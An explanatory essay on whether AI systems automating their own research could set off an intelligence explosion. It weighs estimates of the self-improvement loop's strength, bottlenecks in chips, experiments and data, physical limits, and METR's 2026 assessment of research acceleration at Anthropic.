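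Progress also moved to other kinds of chip. The 37-fold gain in performance per dollar between the two Nvidia AI chips is larger than the 23-fold gain from doubling every two years for nine years. Neural networks do huge numbers of similar calculations that many small processors can share, so AI developers benefited from chips that didn't help older programs. The stalled speed of single processors in 2008 therefore didn't mean that computing would stop getting cheaper. The same probably applies to AI, where one method could run out of improvements while developers make rapid progress with another.

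AI differs from chips in two ways that leave room for it to improve faster than they did. First, improvements can spread faster. A better AI model is a file, so a company can give it to all its artificial researchers on the day it finishes training, whereas a better chip design is of no use until somebody has built or refitted a factory, which can take years, and then made and sold the chips. Second, transistors can't be smaller than atoms, but nobody knows how little computing a given level of intelligence needs.

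The resources needed to sustain progress suggest the opposite. Chip companies had to increase their research effort by about 7 per cent a year, or 18-fold over 43 years, which a growing industry could afford. On the 2025 figures that MacAskill and Moorhouse used, the stock of chips for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, which gives an 18-fold increase in just over three years. Nobody could keep that up for 43 years. If AI progress depends on growth like this, it will have to slow much sooner than Moore's Law did, unless AI gets much better at doing research with the chips it already has.

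## Whether the self-improvement loop is strong enough to speed itself up

AI companies, like chip companies before them, pay for more research every year, but they also get research help from the AI they build, and that help keeps improving. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop must be for progress to speed up without more people or chips. They estimate that it is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Other estimates, based on some of the same evidence, range from a tenth of the required strength to just enough.

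### One trip round the loop

Suppose an AI company finds a way to train its models with 1 per cent less computing. It can now train a slightly more capable model on the same chips. That model is slightly more useful for research, which amounts to a little more research effort (researchers, experiments and AI labour taken together). The extra effort leads to further improvements in training. If these save more than another 1 per cent, each round of the loop produces a bigger gain than the last, and progress speeds up. If they save less, the gains shrink each round.

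Three elasticities multiply to give the size of the gain after one trip:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

Self-sustaining acceleration requires a loop strength above one, much as Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor needs k above one.

The return to research has to allow for research getting harder. Write A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort:

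growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

Here β measures how quickly research gets harder, as it did for chips and corn, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The growth rate stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore

return to research = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ ÷ β

So nobody has to measure λ or β separately, as long as progress has been fairly steady. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the return is 1. A lasting 1 per cent increase in effort then eventually raises efficiency by 1 per cent, when the added difficulty cancels out the added effort. By the same measure, chip research had a return of about 5.

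### A loop of 0.56

Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They set the return to research at 1 because staff numbers and computing at AI companies have also roughly tripled each year.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Across existing models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so an algorithm that reaches the same score with half the training compute would also add about 4.5 points if compute were held fixed.

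With a return of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the response of research effort must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual response seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In an April 2026 report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a survey in which its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which gives

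1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

To reach one, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

A loop of 0.56 could still matter a great deal. A 1 per cent improvement from extra people or chips leads to another 0.56 per cent, then 0.32, then 0.18, and the total approaches 2.3 per cent. If the loop kept that strength, progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop, given the same growth in people and chips. But progress would slow once the number of people and chips stopped growing.

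### How much AI adds to research

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. A METR trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced open-source developers slower, and technical workers in a later METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Those figures would give a loop strength of 0.14 to 0.28.

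A bigger problem is that research also needs computing for experiments, so making engineers more productive raises total research effort by a smaller proportion. A company that spends well will shift money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of research. A 1 per cent increase in an input then raises total effort by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of spending. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If their share of research spending is similar, making them four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, and the loop strength is 0.19.

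But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight accounted for the whole fourfold gain, the recent response would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Something like this may be happening, though probably less abruptly. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI did 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

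### How easily the answer changes

Estimates of algorithmic progress also differ. Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimated in February 2026 that efficiency was improving tenfold a year, not threefold. Cunningham and colleagues list this estimate but don't use it in their calibration. If nothing else changes, using it raises the return to research from 1 to about 2.1. The loop then speeds itself up if one more ECI point adds at least about 7 per cent to research effort, and the 9 per cent from Anthropic's survey is above that threshold. The table gives the loop strength for other combinations, assuming research effort triples each year.

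| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination gives a value above one. That value, 1.18, would fall to one if research effort grew 3.7-fold a year instead of threefold.

Effort may well have grown faster than that recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding inside the company had risen 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 per cent or less. If running AI averaged 5 per cent of research spending during those months, it was growing fast enough to raise the yearly growth in total effort from threefold to about 4.5-fold. But the tenfold estimate came out in February, so it mostly covers the period before this surge.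 A fair calculation would compare progress and effort over the same months, and AI companies haven't published the spending figures this requires.

The calculation also leaves out two loops. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for chips and data. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although most of what they spend still comes from investors. AI can also reduce the computing needed to run AI, so that the same chips support more artificial researchers. Either loop could push the total over one when the main loop alone is below it.

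The second of these seems weak so far. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human work on this task costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little more progress after the first few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, and a stronger model might find improvements that this one missed.

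### Why Naam's loop is weaker

Naam estimates that the loop must become five to ten times stronger, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. This is far below 0.56, even though the chart accompanying the estimate cites Cunningham and colleagues' model. The gap most likely comes from different assumptions about how much AI adds to research. The top figure from Anthropic's survey gives a strength of 0.56. Counting researchers as only a third of research spending lowers it to 0.19, and using the bottom of METR's range lowers it to 0.14, both within Naam's range.

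Cunningham and colleagues describe a different method that also gives Naam's range, though they don't use it for their own result. The method treats a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. Estimates based on a 2023 study imply that one more ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. Suppose a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI models that do research. One more point then adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to its research effort, and the loop strength is 0.10 to 0.20. The tenth is an illustration, since no company publishes this share.

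If a point is equivalent to 15 per cent more AI labour, the loop's strength would fall just short of one even if the company spent its whole research budget on running AI. If a point is equivalent to 30 per cent more, reaching one would take about half of the budget. Both results assume that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one, which is doubtful.

Naam also argues, in Smith's summary, that diminishing returns should make each increase in AI capability speed up research by less than the last. Cunningham and colleagues expect the speedup from each increase to grow for now. Both could be right at different times. The speedup grows as AI takes over more of the work, because improvements to AI then affect a larger share of research. It could shrink later if the remaining tasks are ones AI can't do.

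### What each unit of progress costs

According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

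If the loop had been well above one, progress could have sped up without larger budgets. The rising cost therefore suggests that the loop was below one over the period studied, as in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. But spending can overstate the growth in research if companies bid up the pay of the same few thousand people. It can also understate that growth, because cheaper computing lets a company run far more experiments on the same budget. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index can separate these effects for AI research.

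That ideas are getting harder to find doesn't settle the matter either, since every model in this section already assumes it.

### Better researchers and more of them

A model that adds all research effort into a single quantity treats a brilliant researcher as equivalent to some number of poor ones. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and builds a model in which a large number of weak AI researchers can't make up for a lack of ability.

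The model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If an AI does better work with the same amount of computing, Tadepalli counts that as an improvement in efficiency. So an AI that starts writing better code hasn't become more capable in this sense unless it can also do new tasks.

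If AI can do half of all research tasks at almost no cost, the company can move all its researchers to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. If plentiful AI work can't compensate at all for scarce human work, total research effort can at most double. On Tadepalli's central assumption, AI work can compensate a little, and the limit is about 5.9 times the original effort. AI can raise this limit only by gaining new capabilities, not by becoming more efficient at the tasks it already does. If it could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be roughly 370 times the original effort.

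Improving capability alone also can't keep speeding up research, because computing limits how many AI researchers can run. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. If AI learned to do every task, it would spread the same computing over more tasks. The company would still have a workforce of only 2,000, so its research effort could at most double. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers. In the long run, the slower of the two kinds of improvement determines the pace.

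### An explosion in 49 per cent of draws

Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns to research, and an explosion requires both to be above one. For efficiency, the calculation is much like the return to research above. AI on a fixed task becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms gives

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

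Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing. He estimates, from the time people took on METR's test tasks, that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Together with the assumption about how far AI work can compensate for human work, this gives a return of 3.45.

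Both central estimates are above one, but they are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from the ranges that published evidence supports. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Tadepalli stresses that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and the data mostly describe a period in which people did the research.

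The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for knowing all five other inputs. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85 per cent of draws in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate. AI prices, adjusted for better hardware, imply 3.2-fold a year, and two studies of training compute imply 2.7- and 2.5-fold. The fourth estimate is about 1.1-fold because it counts only improvements that help models of every size. Tadepalli gives the price estimate half the weight. The efficiency return would be 1.36 using the price estimate alone and about 0.1 using the lowest estimate alone.

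The answer also depends on what counts as research effort. In his baseline, Tadepalli counts only people. When he also includes the computing used for experiments, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year. On that measure, the return would fall to 0.8 and the loop would slow down. The data don't clearly support either choice, so the central estimate of 1.07 is weak evidence that the loop is strong enough to speed itself up.

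The estimate of the capability return looks safer, but it relies heavily on extrapolation. Tadepalli estimated the share of long tasks from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. None took longer than 18.5 hours, while research projects can last for months. If the estimate includes tasks as short as an hour, the capability return falls from 3.45 to about 1.4.

### If AI did all the research

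Eth and Davidson assumed that AI has already taken over AI research completely. Tadepalli's capability condition then doesn't matter, because no tasks are left that only people can do. Doubling AI's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If their labour is the only input that matters, progress speeds up whenever the return to research is above one. Eth and Davidson concluded that it probably is, since AI software seems to improve faster than the number of researchers grows.

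Tadepalli collected estimates of this return from several fields.

| Research behind the estimate | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
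| Several fields (Eth and Davidson) | none | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges include values below it. The range for language models, the most relevant field, is entirely above one, though its lower end is only just above.

Naam's figure of five to ten describes how weak the loop is on current data, when AI contributes a modest part of research effort. Full automation would greatly strengthen the loop, since every improvement in AI would then improve the whole research workforce. The loop's present weakness therefore isn't enough to support Naam's claim that progress wouldn't run away even under full automation. He would have to show that the return to research is below one, or that something else, such as computing for experiments, would be in short supply.

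### How fast a loop above one would accelerate

A loop strength just above one would accelerate growth very gently. In Tadepalli's model, if the lower of the two returns is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent, so cumulative research would have to grow about 20,000-fold before the growth rate doubled. At 1.89, the estimate for language models, each doubling would raise the growth rate by 85 per cent. Both loops count as self-sustaining, but most people would call only the stronger one an explosion.

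In Tadepalli's model, any sustained acceleration takes AI to infinite capability in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this is harder to achieve than such economic models suggest, because the time taken by each round of self-improvement would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

Suppose instead that each trip around the loop always takes three months because a new model has to be trained. Capability, on some suitable scale, doubles on the first trip, quadruples on the second, rises eightfold on the third, and so on. After ten trips, or two and a half years, it has risen about 36 quadrillion-fold. AI could therefore become godlike without ever reaching infinite capability and without its training runs getting any shorter. But each trip would have to multiply capability by twice as much as the trip before, in the same three months and on the same chips.

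## Whether chips, experiments and data would hold it back

An AI company whose models did all its research would still need chips to test their ideas, time for the tests to finish and data to train the next model. More thinking can't supply these directly, only help the company use them better, and many estimates of the strength of the self-improvement loop assume that this would be enough. Tadepalli, for example, deliberately leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training, so the 49 per cent of his draws that produce an explosion might not do so if he included them.

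### Can thinking replace experiments?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Whether a shortage of computing for experiments would stop the self-improvement loop depends on how far thinking can replace that computing. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as when researchers design one careful experiment instead of running ten careless ones. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like cooks and ovens.

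Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which a company raises its computing per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one. The table shows how research effort changes if a company's experimental compute stays fixed while its AI labour grows, assuming that the two inputs start with equal weight and that effort starts at 1.

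| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 |

If the elasticity is below one, research effort has a ceiling that more thinking cannot raise. Progress could then keep speeding up only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. In that case, a human team of fixed size would have sped up even without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider that fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

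The two economists tried to measure the elasticity using staff numbers, salaries, chip rental prices and the amount of computing used for training at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per researcher. The economists' estimate was 2.58, which means computing and labour are strong substitutes.

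But the companies' best models also grew, and researchers may have to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the one they hope to improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many near-frontier-size experiments the available computing could run. It gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that experiments and labour are perfect complements.

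A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the best models become 100 times larger, and a company buys 100 times as much computing per researcher. If we measure the amount of computing, the price fell tenfold and purchases per researcher rose 100-fold, so the elasticity is 2. If we count frontier-sized experiments instead, each became ten times more expensive, yet the company bought as many per researcher as before, so the elasticity is 0.

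The second version makes more sense as a description of research, but its data are worse. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data could hardly show labour replacing them. The assumed third is also hard to reconcile with the other estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which implies that experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs. The first version has problems too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way, its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of one. They had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and they don't claim to have settled the matter.

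Smaller experiments could ease the constraint. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size predicts results at full size, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. This would be a one-time gain unless AI kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests, but some of the most valuable improvements in AI's history looked unimpressive in small tests.

### Improvements that need bigger training runs

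By one widely used estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern model and undid its improvements one at a time, such as a newer method for adjusting its weights during training. Most had raised efficiency less than twofold. Together, including the switch to the transformer from the design it replaced, they had raised it less than tenfold. When the researchers added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was still under 100-fold.

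Most of the missing gain seems to come from the size of training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach a low standard and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If that trend continued up to the size of 2023's training runs, the transformer's advantage there would be 352-fold. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more data, which also matters more in big runs, adds another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain the team could reconstruct. For someone doing small training runs, a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold that Moore's Law brings in ten years.

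The study extrapolates a very long way, from transformers with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) to frontier models with many thousands of times more. Few people have tuned the older design carefully at large sizes, so its disadvantage could be smaller than it looks. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Still, it suggests that some of what researchers have measured as better algorithms may have come from bigger training runs, which would weaken the case for expecting AI to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips.

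Forethought, a research organisation, suggests in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve the return to research, cutting the central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.95. The loop needs a return above one to accelerate, so it would fall just short. Forethought mostly argues that the loop would accelerate, but concedes that this problem "could very plausibly block" it.

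Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case. Write A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute. The usual assumption is that capability is A × T, so a better algorithm is as good as more chips. Suppose instead that

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

An algorithm now helps only as long as there is enough computing to exploit it.

| A | T | Usual assumption | Extreme case |
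|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. An automated laboratory could discover excellent algorithms and then have to wait years for the chips to run them. Progress could still be fast. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and in the extreme case where good algorithms are already available, this would raise capability 16-fold a year. But capability would accelerate only if the supply of chips did. Chips need factories, power and data centres, and American developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

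Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why past progress might be a poor guide. AI companies were buying more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that worked well on more chips and had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed supply. An AI told to improve itself on fixed chips would look for those methods, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. This is a fair objection to assuming that algorithmic progress will always favour scale, but nobody has yet shown that the search would succeed. University researchers have had strong reasons to make small training runs more efficient, yet on the figures above, small runs improved slowly.

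### A spurt that stops

AI might also speed up only part of the work and leave a weak link. When the computing costs of two necessary processes add up, overall efficiency depends on the efficiency of each:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, A starts at 1. If AI then improves only the second process, doubling A₂ raises A to 1.33. Further doublings raise it to 1.6, 1.78 and 1.88, and even an infinite A₂ would raise it only to 2. If AI doubled A₂ every month, the company's overall efficiency would rise by a third in the first month and by 6 per cent in the fourth. Someone who measured only the first month or two might think an explosion had begun.

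The size of the spurt depends on how much of the computing AI can reduce. If the second process used 90 per cent of the computing at the start, the ceiling would be a tenfold gain instead of a twofold one. People working on the first process could raise the ceiling, but only at human speed. The company would also use its AI to work on whatever was holding it back, so several spurts with pauses between them may be more likely than a single one.

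Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little computing, as with making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of computing to test. Gundlach and colleagues found that one change of architecture supplied 72 per cent of the gains they measured. If they are right, AI may be best at the kind of research that has mattered least so far. It could still make up for this by running far more architecture experiments than people ever did, if it had enough chips.

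### Research that has to happen in order

Plenty of chips wouldn't remove every delay. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, each depending on the results of the last.

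AI research has the same problem. Much of a training run has to wait for earlier steps to finish, so more chips allow more runs at once without making each run much shorter. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they found. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that a project can use only a limited number of researchers at any given time. If a laboratory knows how to coordinate only 10,000 agents, running a million won't help until it finds better ways to organise them.

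Standard models of automated research leave out this limit. They allow for some duplication, but in them doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already billions of researchers. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard results still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself improves, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises even more slowly, automation might raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

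Nobody knows which of these applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. In one discouraging early result, *Does AI speed up research?* estimates that in March 2026 an agent could find improvements worth about a week of a professional's work, but that running it twice didn't produce two weeks' worth. It compares the agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the low branches. If that comparison is right, better coordination wouldn't help much, because the agents would need to become more capable.

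Trammell still thinks automating research would probably produce an explosion. AIs doing research can start with identical memories and share every experiment log, so they should be much easier to coordinate than people. They could become cleverer as well as more numerous. Today, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers may learn to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

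The time it takes to produce each new generation of AI sets another limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that however much research a company does, a gain can feed back only once per development cycle. Suppose each extra gain in one generation leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next. The extra gain can then grow at most 2.25-fold in a year with a new generation every six months, or 130-fold with one every month. A company that already has more researchers than it can use would do better to shorten the cycle than to add researchers.

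### Whether data would run out

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the AI progress that extra computing can't explain comes from better training data, so it shouldn't all be called "algorithmic progress". If so, the self-improvement loop depends on a supply of good data as well as on good ideas.

Patel and Han measured this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the study Patel cited in reply to Wu. In the small models they trained, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the best public collections drew on the whole web and used a trained filter to select the pages most useful for training. But most of the collections were different selections from the same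 archive of web pages, and choosing more carefully from a fixed archive can bring only limited gains.

Small models may exaggerate the importance of data, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. A small test also misses what Patel and Han consider the main benefit of better designs, that they made very large training runs possible. Still, the result and the work on scale together leave less progress for new algorithms to explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that most progress in AI software might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain might come from using a handful of inventions at larger scale. Millidge sees signs that true algorithmic progress has begun to contribute more.

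Forethought argues that a lack of data would slow the loop without stopping it. Better software needs less data to reach the same capability, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Data quality is a harder problem. So far, companies have improved their data by bringing it closer to expert human standards, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models for AI to learn from. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. It will also have to master its own inventions without the millions of tutorials and programs that people have written for today's methods.

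Forethought expects these handicaps to be about equally large at every stage. If three successive improvements would otherwise have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. The argument works only if the handicap doesn't grow. If the need for better data made the first stage take twice as long, the second four times as long and the third eight times as long, each would take 24 months and progress would no longer accelerate. AI can already learn beyond the human level where a computer can check the answers, but it's less clear how it would do so where only an expert can judge them.

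A lack of data could also delay the start of the loop. AI has plenty of code to learn from but much less data on how good researchers decide what to try, and Forethought thinks this might significantly delay full automation. It is less worried about data after that point. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That would be enough only if AI could by then learn as efficiently as people do and employers agreed to share the recordings.

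### What physics and logic rule out

Even a perfect reasoner would have limits. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretically ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every explanation of its observations that a computer could express and gives more weight to simpler ones. No agent can do better on average across all the possible worlds those explanations describe. AIXI would still start out ignorant and have to learn by observing and trying things, and no real computer could run it.

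Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list several limits on any real system. Signals can't travel faster than light. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, a maximum speed of computation and a maximum amount of information that a given space and energy can hold. No measurement is perfectly precise, so some things will stay unpredictable. It is also logically impossible to write a program that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

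Most of these limits are a long way off. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Recent AI chips use very roughly 10⁻¹² joules for each arithmetic operation, over 300 million times as much. An operation on numbers with many digits may erase a hundred bits or so, but that would still leave room for a millionfold improvement. Computing per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If energy efficiency improved at that rate, a millionfold gain would take about 34 years.

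The limits on computation are harder to locate. If each extra item in a problem doubles the number of possibilities to search, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more items. But a cleverer method may avoid most of the search, and Genewein and colleagues note that good approximate answers often need far less computing than the worst case suggests. Some supposed limits are only conjectures. Computer scientists had long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations that their AI systems had produced. The theorem about whether programs stop, however, has been proven, so no AI will overturn it.

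Genewein and colleagues see no reason for AI to level off near human intelligence, particularly if many systems work together. By their standard, a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Yet they say we can't tell from the known limits whether even such a system could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Experiments on living bodies and whole economies would still run in real time unless accurate enough simulations could replace them, and building anything would take materials and energy as well as a design.

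## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies keep their budgets, experiments and best models secret, so most estimates of how strongly AI speeds up its own development rely on public data. In 2026, however, Anthropic let the evaluation group METR study its research from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the most direct public evidence on the self-improvement loop so far. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

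### What METR could see

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 staff and studied Anthropic's figures on headcount, AI use and training compute. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or the unreleased models, so they depended heavily on data the company chose to supply.

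Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and rapid progress impresses investors. But it also alarms regulators, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down.

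*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives two more details that bear on METR's independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

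Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Without this material, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement, although METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

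### From 15 points a year to 29

METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 using reasonable alternative methods, and 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

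The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that scores jumped only once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise rose at the old pace. One could argue that from the public models alone, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

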